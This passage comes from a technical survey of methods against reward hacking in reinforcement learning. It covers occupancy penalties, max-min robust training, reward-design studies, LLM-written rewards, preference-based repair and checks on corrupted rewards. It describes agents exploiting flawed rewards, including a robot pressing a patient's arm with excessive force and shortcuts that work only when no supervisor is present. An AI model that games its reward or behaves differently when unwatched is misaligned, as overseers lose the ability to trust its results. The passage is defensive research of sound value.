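| States, KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 | – |
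| States, chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 | – |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 | – |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 | – |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 | – |

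Every penalty prevents the collapse that happens without one, at least in the median run. In traffic and insulin, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions closes about 85 percent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the epidemic, even the best penalty closes only a fifth of that gap. In the tomato garden, the penalized agent beats the one trained on the true reward, so the last row is not an upper bound.

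The evidence for occupancy penalties is strongest in the insulin task, as the argument about accumulated doses predicts. Action penalties do no better there than the base policy, while occupancy penalties do much better. The choice matters less in traffic, where a chi-squared penalty gives −1.29 when applied to actions and −1.15 when applied to states and actions. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared does much better in the tomato garden, but KL gives the best result in the epidemic task.

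A median can look good even when one of the runs fails. With a KL penalty on states alone, the median traffic result is a respectable −1.34, but a standard deviation of 22.6 on that scale means at least one of the five runs must have hacked the reward. The same thing happened with the language model, where GPT-4o-mini preferred one of the five KL runs' answers to the base model's only 12 percent of the time. All five chi-squared runs won between 52 and 54 percent of these comparisons, which is consistent but not much of an improvement.

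### Training for the worst case

ORPO still optimises one particular proxy. Liu and colleagues treat the proxy as a clue to the true reward. They consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the base policy, and look for the policy whose return is highest when the least favourable of them turns out to be the true one:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R_r}\; J(\pi,R).$$

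Here $\mathcal R_r$ is the set of those reward functions, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Searching through all of them sounds hopeless, but the inner minimum has an exact formula. With $g_\pi$ again as the scaled gain in proxy return, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; r\,g_\pi - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}) - g_\pi^2}.$$

This can be read as a game against an opponent who picks the true reward. A fraction $r$ of that reward has to follow the proxy, so the opponent can't change the first term. The opponent can choose the rest freely, and uses it to punish whatever the agent does more often than the base policy. But part of the agent's change in behaviour is a move towards higher proxy reward, and the opponent can't punish that part without breaking the correlation. The formula therefore subtracts $g_\pi^2$, unlike ORPO's penalty.

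In the example with A, B and C, the policy that gives up A for C shifts its time exactly in line with the proxy, so the opponent has nothing to exploit. This raises the guaranteed gain from 1.8 points under the earlier theorem to 3.3, which equals the actual gain.

Planning for every possible reward function may be too cautious, since most of them make no sense as goals. The second version of the method therefore considers only weighted sums of known features, with weights that can't be negative:

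$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta\ge 0,\;\theta^\top\phi\,\in\,\mathcal R_r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\bigl[\theta^\top\phi(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features, such as speed, acceleration and headway, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. This version addresses misweighting. Liu and colleagues don't apply it to the insulin task, whose proxy has only one feature, or to the tomato garden, whose reward can't be split into features.

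### Reading the worst-case weights

A designer can use the worst-case weights to see which priorities a trained policy serves worst. In traffic, the proxy gives headway, the distance between cars, a tenth of the weight of speed. For the policy trained against all correlated rewards, the worst-case weights are 0.01 for speed, 0.02 for acceleration and 0.96 for headway, so this policy would do worst if people cared mainly about headway. The designer could then check whether headway should have more weight in the proxy.

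In the epidemic simulation, the restriction stage has the largest worst-case weight for all four trained policies that Liu and colleagues compare. They then repeat the calculation with political cost, the feature missing from the proxy, included. For the ORPO policy, political cost has a weight of 0.95, the highest of any feature. This correctly identifies the missing feature, but only because the experimenters already had a measure of political cost to add.

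### Results against ORPO

Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO software trained its discriminator too little. In the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout, which is the loss of a network that always answers fifty-fifty ($2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$). With many more updates per round, the loss dropped below 0.2. The finding of too little training seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues' check in the insulin task, where the discriminator's output was close to the correct ratio, although a network can do well on one task and badly on another. A very low loss doesn't prove accuracy, because a network that makes 200 passes over the same batch may partly memorise it.

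The comparison also includes ORPO\*, which is ORPO with the longer discriminator training, to separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the new objective. The table gives each policy's true return and its score under the worst-case reward. The base policy's worst-case score is zero by construction, because every reward in the set averages zero under that policy.

| Method | Traffic, true | Traffic, worst case | Epidemic, true | Epidemic, worst case | Insulin, true (thousands) | Insulin, worst case |
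|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | 0 | −12.01 | 0 | −79.7 | 0 |
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 | −12.84 | −5,310,000 | −49.7 | −27.5 |
| ORPO\* | −799 | −13,500 | −11.06 | −4,460,000 | −48.3 | −8.8 |
| Max-min | −750 | −268 | −11.01 | −63 | −48.2 | −1.7 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −11,900 | −9.90 | −682,000 | – | – |

Max-min has by far the best worst-case score, but it is trained to maximise that score, so the true returns are a more informative comparison. On true return, the results are mixed. ORPO is best in traffic, in the tomato garden (9.10 against 8.24) and on the language model (16.51 against 16.32), while linear max-min is clearly best in the epidemic. ORPO does worse than the base policy in the epidemic, which makes this rerun a case of reward hacking under the definition proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues, who also developed ORPO. With other coefficients, ORPO's return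 in the epidemic ranged from −12.49 to −11.45.

A policy that copied the base policy would score zero on the max-min objective, as the first row shows. Every trained policy in the table scores below zero, so the training has not come close to solving the max-min problem. Estimating ratios with a neural network and updating the policy in small, noisy steps is evidently a poor approximation of the exact formula.

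In a separate test that is fairer to the older method, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights at each of several correlation levels and averaged each policy's return over them. Max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in both the traffic and epidemic simulations. Random weights represent a designer's uncertainty better than a hostile opponent does, so this is probably the best evidence for max-min.

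Better discriminators also take longer to train. On one graphics card, the insulin task took about 7 hours with the original ORPO and 37 with the longer training, and the traffic task went from 5 hours to 10.

### Setting the penalty without the true reward

The most serious objection to the ORPO results is that the researchers used the true reward to choose each coefficient, and a real designer wouldn't have it. The results depend heavily on this choice. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions works best with a coefficient of 0.00004. At half that value, the median is still good but the standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 30. At a quarter of the best value, the agent hacks its reward as badly as it would with no penalty.

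The detailed results of Laidlaw and colleagues offer a partial reply, although they don't make it themselves. For this penalty, the best coefficient in traffic, insulin and the tomato garden was one fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. In the epidemic, one fifth gave −12.18, just above the base policy. A designer can measure that standard deviation without the true reward, so one who fixed the fraction at one fifth in advance would have avoided hacking on all four tasks, judging by the medians. We don't know whether the rule would work on a fifth task. The theory doesn't explain it, since a coefficient of one fifth is correct only if the correlation is 0.98.

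A heavier penalty also isn't always safer. With a coefficient equal to the full standard deviation, the insulin agent's median return was −113.3 thousand, much worse than the base policy's −72.6 thousand. An exact penalty of that size should have kept the agent close to the base policy. Presumably the estimated penalty was so noisy that it changed the agent's policy erratically.

Max-min replaces the coefficient with the correlation $r$, which is just as unknown. Liu and colleagues trained a policy for each value of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and aimed to keep the one with the best worst-case return, which they can calculate without the true reward. The settings they kept all did better than the base policy, but seven of the nine values gave a lower true return than the base policy in traffic, as did six of nine in the epidemic and insulin tasks. The results therefore depend heavily on the selection,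 which also has a logical weakness. A larger $r$ means a smaller set of possible rewards, so the worst cases being compared are not equally bad.

A designer who can get true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour could estimate the correlation directly. With 100 independent samples and an estimate of 0.5, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end to be careful. They also suggest, but do not test, choosing the policy that minimises regret, meaning its shortfall from the best available policy, whatever the correlation turns out to be. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) studies a regret objective for language models.

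### What the base policy leaves out

All of these methods need a base policy that is already decent. Many real settings have one, such as human driving or a hospital's existing dosing controller, and if the base policy is nearly optimal, a policy with a positive bound is nearly optimal too. The methods are less useful when good behaviour is something the base policy rarely or never shows. Suppose the base policy spends 1 percent of its time in an excellent situation. A policy that spends half its time there has a chi-squared divergence of at least 24 and needs a proxy gain of several standard deviations to offset this, while no gain is large enough if the base policy never reaches that situation.

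This may be what limits the epidemic agents' performance. Like the distance detectors, a penalty doesn't distinguish better policies from worse ones, so it also discourages the much better policies that training on the true reward produces.

The protection also depends on detecting when the agent reaches a state that the base policy never visits. In theory the ratio is infinite in such a state, but the discriminator learns from samples and may give it an ordinary value. Liu and colleagues found no such states in the epidemic and insulin tasks for any policy, and they suspect that the discriminator missed them.

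In the tomato garden, the researchers could count visits directly. ORPO spent 0.025 percent of its time in state-action pairs that the base policy never reached in 1,000 runs, compared with 0.003 percent for ORPO\* and 0.001 percent for max-min. These shares are small, but the correlation puts no limit on how bad the reward there could be, so the researchers leave these pairs out of the worst-case scores. On the remaining pairs, ORPO\* scores −1.09 and max-min −1.37. Max-min does better overall only if the reward for an unvisited pair could be lower than about −13,500, on a scale where the base policy's rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

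## Correcting the reward function or protecting it from corruption

ORPO and max-min training leave a flawed reward function as it is and limit how far an agent can exploit it. Designers can also fix the function itself. Most write a reward by hand, train an agent, watch what it does and edit the reward until they like the result. When Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

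### A reward for a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, over half of them PhD students, an hour to design a reward for a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. The food is in one corner and the water in another. The agent can eat only if it is at the food and isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They received \$40, and another \$10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

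Participants could have used the true score as the reward, with 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 percent of participants also rewarded or penalized something else, usually to speed up learning.

The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and comparing that policy's true score with the best achievable. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards passed, but only 47 percent passed when the two were as far apart as possible. Since the agent has to handle any layout, more than half of the experts had specified the wrong task.

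One participant's reward was −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for only hungry, 0.5 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. This ranks the worst state lowest and the best state highest, but when the food is far from the water, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. An agent that stays there gets 0.5 points a step. A successful trip to the food raises this to 1 for about ten steps, until the agent is thirsty again, for a gain of roughly 5 points. The agent then walks back hungry and thirsty, and loses 0.55 points a step compared with having stayed. If the food is three steps away, it loses 1.65 points on the walk back and the trip is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, it loses 4.95 points, and about six trips in ten fail because the agent becomes thirsty before it arrives.

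Most participants (83 percent) chose reward values by judging how good each state is. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, even though the return is based on that sum. The designer of the reward above was among that 30 percent and remarked that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty might collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but the reward still has this flaw.

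Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions for the gridworld by the true score they led to. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 had almost nothing to do with the ranking at 0.8: the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward gave about 139,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with one algorithm, and about 15,000 with another. (Those averages come from 30 repeat runs. In the original ten runs, from which the researchers had picked this reward as an extreme case, the figures were 232,000 and 107.)

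They report that 68 percent of the experts they could assess had overfitted their reward, meaning that with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward the expert had tried and dropped did clearly better than the one they kept. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because the experts tried about four rewards each, which gave several discarded rewards a chance to do better, and the test ignored which algorithm the expert had chosen. The finding about invalid rewards is stronger, because those rewards would mislead even a perfect learner.

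Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assumed in *Inverse Reward Design* that the written reward works in the layouts its designer had in mind and fails in others. They proposed that an agent treat this reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training situations, infer which goals could have produced it, and act cautiously wherever those goals disagree.

### Checking a reward on paper

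Some errors in a reward function can be found without training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and ran a series of checks on their reward functions. One check compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the papers, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return. This can easily happen when a reward function rewards progress, because the reward for half the journey may outweigh a single penalty at the end.

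A stricter check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let $G$ be the return of each outcome and $p$ the probability of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100, parking earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −900. Then $p = 0.9$, so driving earns more than parking on average if the car completes more than nine trips per crash, which means crashing less than once every 95 kilometres. To raise that threshold to 500,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the return for a crash at about −5 million.

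By this measure, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where this is less alarming.)

A designer who tunes the reward until the agent learns something will tend to end up with such a lenient penalty, because a realistic one would teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

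These checks depend on someone thinking of the right outcomes to compare. Comparing an orderly merge with a blocked ramp would expose the flaw in the average-speed reward for merging traffic, but a designer who had thought of the blocked ramp would probably have written a different reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns such comparisons into a score for how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's.

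### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write and edit reward functions. Most current methods descend from Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes it, a language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. The software trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. The language model then receives data on how each term of that reward changed during training, and writes the next batch. In one round for a robot that had to press a button, the best of eight rewards produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

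*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Most were hard to tell apart. The best was REvolve, which keeps a population of good rewards rather than only the best one. When the researchers tested 30 design choices separately, only four clearly helped, and a simple method built from such choices beat all six.

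Over five rounds of search, the winning rewards generally came no closer to the reference reward, the hand-written one that comes with each environment, and closeness to it did not predict a better score. The search optimises the selection metric rather than gradually uncovering the "right" reward function. The language model's reward is only a means of training a policy that does well on that metric, so the metric's flaws matter most.

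In this comparison, most methods selected rewards using the simulator's success signal in one group of tasks and the reference reward in the other three groups. The reference rewards were exploitable. Two of the researchers rated videos of 67 policies for a humanoid robot that had to walk or crawl. Nine policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward needed for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Because the strange behaviour might have been a quirk of training, the researchers also hand-wrote simple scripts, which earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

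Odd movement isn't necessarily reward hacking, since a robot that flails forward at the right speed has arguably done what the task requires. A clearer case is a task in which a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

Some methods avoid the reference reward by having a vision-language model judge frames from a video of the policy, but the model's judgment is also a proxy. The model was least accurate at telling good policies from very good ones. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Force and speed are also hard for both people and models to see in a video. Human ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the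 benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid ones.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested on the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato tasks, keeps the designer's proxy reward $\tilde R$ and adds a correction $g$ to it. The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. It starts at zero, and the method improves it in rounds:

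1. Train a policy on the current reward, $\tilde R + g$.
2. Record $k$ episodes of this policy and $k$ episodes of the base policy, and ask a person which is better in each of the $k^2$ possible pairs.
3. Refit $g$ to all the comparisons collected so far, and start again.

Here, unlike in ORPO, the base policy provides a contrast with whatever the agent is currently doing. The base policy needn't be good, and the agent doesn't have to stay close to it. A rival method lacked this contrast because it compared only its agent's own episodes. In the tomato garden, its agent headed for the sprinkler in every episode, and in the better ones it watered a few extra tomatoes on the way. The method therefore learned to value those tomatoes but learned nothing about the other half of the garden.

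The method fits $g$ by minimising a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\tilde R+g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal D^+|}\sum_{\mathcal D^+}\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\bigr] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal D^-|}\sum_{\mathcal D^-} g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2.$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along it. $\mathcal D^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly, $\mathcal D^-$ contains the pairs it ranks wrongly, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms. $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the standard loss for learning from preferences. It assumes that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the return of $\tau_1$ minus the return of $\tau_2$. The loss is small when the corrected reward makes the person's choices likely.

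The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The $\lambda_2$ term discourages raising the reward of the better episode in a pair that the proxy got wrong. Suppose the proxy gives a blocked ramp 10 points and an orderly merge 6, and a person prefers the merge. The correction could reverse the order by adding 5 points to the merge or subtracting 5 from the blocked ramp, and $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ has the same value either way. The $\lambda_2$ term penalizes the first option, so the correction lowers the reward for blocking the ramp. This is usually better because the preferred episode often comes from a mediocre base policy, and raising its reward would teach the agent to copy that policy's mistakes.

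### Results of the repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran each method with three seeds on all four tasks. In the epidemic, insulin and tomato tasks, agents trained on the repaired reward did much better after only two corrections than agents from every rival method. The rivals included policies kept near the base policy with the best of ORPO's penalties, and methods that learned a whole reward function from comparisons. In traffic, one method that learned its reward function from scratch did just as well. No rival finished ahead on any task within the numbers of comparisons they tried.

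Three seeds are very few for such variable experiments, and the researchers later added six more. With nine seeds, the repair method was significantly better than each rival in at least one round on every task except traffic. In the traffic task, a blocked ramp may be so much worse than ordinary merging that almost any method learns to avoid it from a few hundred comparisons.

Both the loss and the use of the base policy seem to matter. With only the standard preference loss, results were worse and less stable on all four tasks. Other repair methods given the new loss still needed more comparisons, except again in traffic. Removing just one of the two extra terms hurt results only in the epidemic task, where the $\lambda_1$ term mattered more, and in the insulin task, where the $\lambda_2$ term mattered more. An untrained base policy that acted at random worked about as well as a sensible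 one. A random proxy reward did not work in the tomato garden, so the proxy has to contain some information about the goal.

The researchers also repaired a few other proxies. In one of them, an epidemic reward, the penalty for critical cases was a twentieth of its true size. This is a plain case of misweighting, which the usual versions of the four tasks lack, and the method repaired it well. (They present it as a test on a "pessimistic" proxy, one that gives too little reward. A reward with too small a penalty gives too much, so the label seems to be wrong.)

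The researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, rather than collecting them from people, because paying experts for so many judgements would have cost too much. Each round used 361 comparisons each in the traffic and tomato garden tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the epidemic task. Two rounds of the epidemic task would therefore require 12,482 judgements about which of two six-month epidemics went better, or 208 hours of work at a minute per judgement. A person could finish sooner by putting the episodes in order, since each round involves only 158 different episodes and ordering them would take far fewer comparisons.

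Real people would also make different mistakes from the simulated person, who sees the whole episode, weighs every term of the true reward correctly and errs mainly when two episodes are nearly equal. In the tomato garden, results got worse when the researchers made this person less reliable, so that a choice that had been right 90 percent of the time was right only 75 percent. They did not test consistent errors, such as always overlooking the political cost of a lockdown. The method would presumably learn such errors.

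For a simplified version of the method, if one round's correction leads to the same policy as the previous round's, that policy is provably at least as good as the base policy by the true reward. The correction already takes into account comparisons between this policy and the base policy, so if the policy were worse, the corrected reward would no longer favour it. The proof requires error-free judgements and an agent that finds the best policy for each reward, and neither condition holds in the experiments.

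The comparisons only cover behaviour that agents reached in the training time used for the repair, which may be why the repaired insulin reward failed under longer training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training the final policy for the same length of time as the policies used in the repair. This is sensible, but it implies a limit on how hard anyone can safely optimise a repaired reward.

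### Judging an experience before learning from it

Preference-based repair needs a person because the designer's reward was wrong from the beginning. Sometimes the reward is correct at first but is corrupted later, for example when a sensor fails or the agent finds a way to interfere with the measurement. By then the agent has learned what ordinary rewards look like, and it can use that knowledge to check whether new ones look suspect. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built such an agent in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*.

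Their method works with agents that store their experiences in a memory and learn by replaying them. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent begins with a set of experiences that contain no hacking, and from these it learns a reward model $\hat R$, which predicts the reward for each state and action, and a value function $\hat Q$, which predicts the return from there on. When a new reward differs from the model's prediction by more than a set amount, the agent does the following before storing the experience:

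1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It runs both copies in a simulation for $n$ steps and scores them with its present reward model and value function:
$$\hat J(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi\bigl[\hat R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma \hat R(s_1,a_1)+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}\hat R(s_{n-1},a_{n-1})+\gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n)\bigr].$$
3. It stores the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

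In the Box Moving gridworld, the agent's task is to move a box upwards. One cell gives a spurious reward of 5, but pressing it repeatedly moves the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from this reward keeps pressing the cell. The agent's current reward model was not trained on the 5-point reward and rewards only upward movement, so it gives the copy a low score and the agent discards the experience. In another version, collecting the 5 points doesn't interfere with moving the box, so the agent accepts the experience and learns to do both. Agents that used a simpler rule, discarding every surprising reward, couldn't distinguish these cases and failed to reach the best policy.

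The copies need a fair amount of training, 5,000 steps in the standard gridworld settings. Opryshko and colleagues tried comparing the policy before and after a single step instead, but this didn't reliably prevent hacking. One step hardly changes the behaviour. By the time the behaviour does change, the agent's reward model and value function have also learned the spurious reward, so they rate the new behaviour favourably.

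If $\hat J$ is always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the difference between two scores is off by at most $2\epsilon$. The agent will then reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and accept any that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. But the error bound must also hold for the hacking copy, which visits states that the initial experiences may not cover, where a learned model is least reliable.

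### Spurious rewards for robots

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and on three standard simulated robots. For the robots, they added bonuses that mimic tampering or faulty sensors, and they excluded these bonuses from the true score.

| Robot | What triggers the bonus | Size of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target | Keeping its tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps | 50, once |
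| Ant, a four-legged walker | Contact force above 400 at a forward speed above 3.5 | Ten times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | Front tip lower than −0.23 metres at a speed above 6 | 1 per millimetre below zero |

The walkers' bonuses are very large. A half-cheetah running at 6 metres per second normally earns at most 6 points a step, and the faulty sensor adds at least 230. The ant's bonus is at least 4,000. An agent that compares rewards with its predictions is unlikely to miss them, so these tasks don't test whether it would notice a subtle fault.

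The researchers compared four agents over ten seeds: the new method, the same learning algorithm without the check, an "Oracle" trained on the true reward, and a frozen policy that stopped learning after the initial experiences. The agents without the check hacked their rewards. Those with it came close to the Oracle's true score in all seven environments, although their average on the half-cheetah was slightly lower. The frozen policy did much worse on the robots, whose initial experiences came from random movement, so the agents with the check must have learned a good deal afterwards. Checking experiences made training on the robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

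An additional experiment makes the method look less necessary. The researchers froze only the reward model after the initial experiences and let the agent learn from its predictions, ignoring the observed rewards and checking nothing. This much simpler agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven environments, including all three robot tasks. (In one of the ten ant runs, it did exploit an error in the frozen model and its true score collapsed.)

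That leaves two gridworlds as possible evidence for the check. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut leads through a cell that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the true score always includes the penalty. The simpler agent took the shortcut and did far worse than the protected one. The protected agent also did better in a version of the tomato garden where a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered, but the researchers had given it a simulation that tracks the tomatoes' real state. The simpler agent had no such simulation, which the researchers acknowledge makes the comparison unfair, so only Absent Supervisor provides clean evidence for the check.

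One advantage of the protected agent over ORPO is that it doesn't have to stay near a base policy. Opryshko and colleagues calculated that in the Rocks and Diamonds gridworld, no strength of ORPO's penalty would have ranked the Oracle's policy above both the frozen policy and the hack.

### Bad rewards and corrupted ones

Opryshko and colleagues point out that this kind of check can't help with the boat in CoastRunners. From the first lap, the game awards points for hitting targets, so the reward model learns that targets are valuable. When the agent later evaluates circling in the lagoon, the model predicts a high reward.

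Mathematically, a badly written reward like the boat's is no different from a corrupted one like the half-cheetah's. Each is a true reward plus an unwanted term, and someone could have written the half-cheetah's bonus into its reward function by mistake. The half-cheetah is protected because its initial experiences came from random movement, which almost never triggers the bonus. If they had come from a fast runner that often dipped its head, the reward model would have learned the bonus as part of the task.

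Even clean experiences do not protect an agent when the flaw follows from a rule that it has learned correctly. In merging traffic, an agent could start with only examples of human driving, in which nobody blocks the ramp. If its reward model learned from these that reward depends on average speed, it would predict a high reward for blocking the ramp. A cruder model that had only learned to recognise normal driving might predict a low reward, so here a more accurate model of the proxy gives less protection.

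The insulin task is harder still. When cost is the proxy and health is the true reward, an agent that gives too little insulin incurs the low cost its model predicts. The observed reward matches the expected one, so the check never runs. Detecting the underdosing requires looking at the patient's blood sugar.

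## Control tasks that return several rewards at once

The insulin simulator computes the patient's blood sugar at every step, but a reward based only on cost leaves it out. A multi-objective task returns such quantities as separate rewards, one per objective, so nobody has to weight them in advance. Many of these tasks are older single-reward tasks that now return the reward terms without adding them together.

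### Taking a reward apart

The half-cheetah's standard software computes speed and effort separately, then combines them in its last step, `reward = forward_reward - ctrl_cost`. A poster by Felten and Alegre shows that MO-Gymnasium, the multi-objective counterpart of the Gymnasium library, changes that line to `reward = np.array([forward_reward, -ctrl_cost])`. The body, physics and actions stay the same.

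Combining speed and torque into a single reward loses information. A half-cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second with squared torques adding up to 3 earns a standard reward of 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.7. One that runs at 4.8 metres per second with squared torques adding up to 1 earns the same reward. The two-reward version returns (5, −3) for the first and (4.8, −1) for the second.

Several other simulated robots have the same two reward terms. The weights below turn each vector back into the standard reward and come from the Farama Foundation's documentation for the half-cheetah, *MO-Humanoid*, *MO-Walker2D*, *MO-Hopper* and *MO-Swimmer*. The last two columns follow from the number of torques and their limits.

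| Robot | Weight on speed | Weight on effort | Largest possible effort per step | Extra speed that pays for it (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Humanoid | 1.25 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.006 |
| Hopper | 1 | 0.001 | 3 | 0.003 |
| Swimmer | 1 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.0002 |

In the last three standard tasks, the penalty for effort is very small. A swimmer that uses both joints at full effort needs to gain only a fifth of a millimetre per second to offset it. Speed and energy use still conflict physically, but the standard weights make that conflict barely affect the total reward. A user of the two-reward version can restore the trade-off by weighting energy use more heavily.

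The hopper, a one-legged robot, also has a third objective, jumping high, which has a weight of 0 in the standard task. Its standard reward includes a bonus for staying healthy (upright) that isn't one of the three objectives. The published weights are supposed to recover the standard reward, so the bonus is presumably part of the forward reward.

### Bonuses for staying alive

The best-known set of multi-objective robot tasks comes from Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, who built seven of them and called the set the first benchmark of its kind for robot control. They run on MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the half-cheetah. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, give the general form of the rewards:

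$$r_{\text{speed}} = v + r_{\text{alive}}, \qquad r_{\text{energy}} = -\sum_i a_i^2 + r_{\text{alive}} + C, \qquad r_{\text{height}} = \Delta h + r_{\text{alive}} + C.$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed, $a_i$ are the torques, and $\Delta h$ is how far the robot jumps above its starting height. Most of the tasks use speed and energy as objectives, and one version of the hopper adds height as a third. Every objective includes the alive bonus $r_{\text{alive}}$. The constant $C$ shifts the rewards into the positive range.

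Adding a constant to the reward at each step is harmless in the half-cheetah, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps and every policy collects the same extra amount. But the hopper's episode ends early if its height falls to 0.7 or its torso tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), so any reward given at each step also rewards the hopper for not falling.

Three hypothetical hoppers show how much this matters. The racer moves at 3 metres per second with an effort of 1 and falls after 300 steps. The plodder moves at 0.8 metres per second with an effort of 0.2 and never falls. The faller makes no forward progress, with an effort of 0.1, and falls after 20 steps. Returns are undiscounted sums over the episode, and $C$ is zero.

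| Hopper | Speed, no bonus | Energy, no bonus | Speed, bonus of 1 | Energy, bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racer | 900 | −300 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Plodder | 800 | −200 | 1,800 | 800 |
| Faller | 0 | −2 | 20 | 18 |

Without the bonus, all three policies are on the Pareto front, and the best way to save energy is to fall over at once. Adding the bonus makes the plodder dominate the other two, which removes the trade-off. Most designers would be glad to rule out the faller, but whether they also want to rule out the racer depends on what the robot is for. The size of the bonus determines whether the racer is ruled out, even though no one has chosen how to weight the objectives.

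The constant has a less obvious effect. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on energy, the combined reward is

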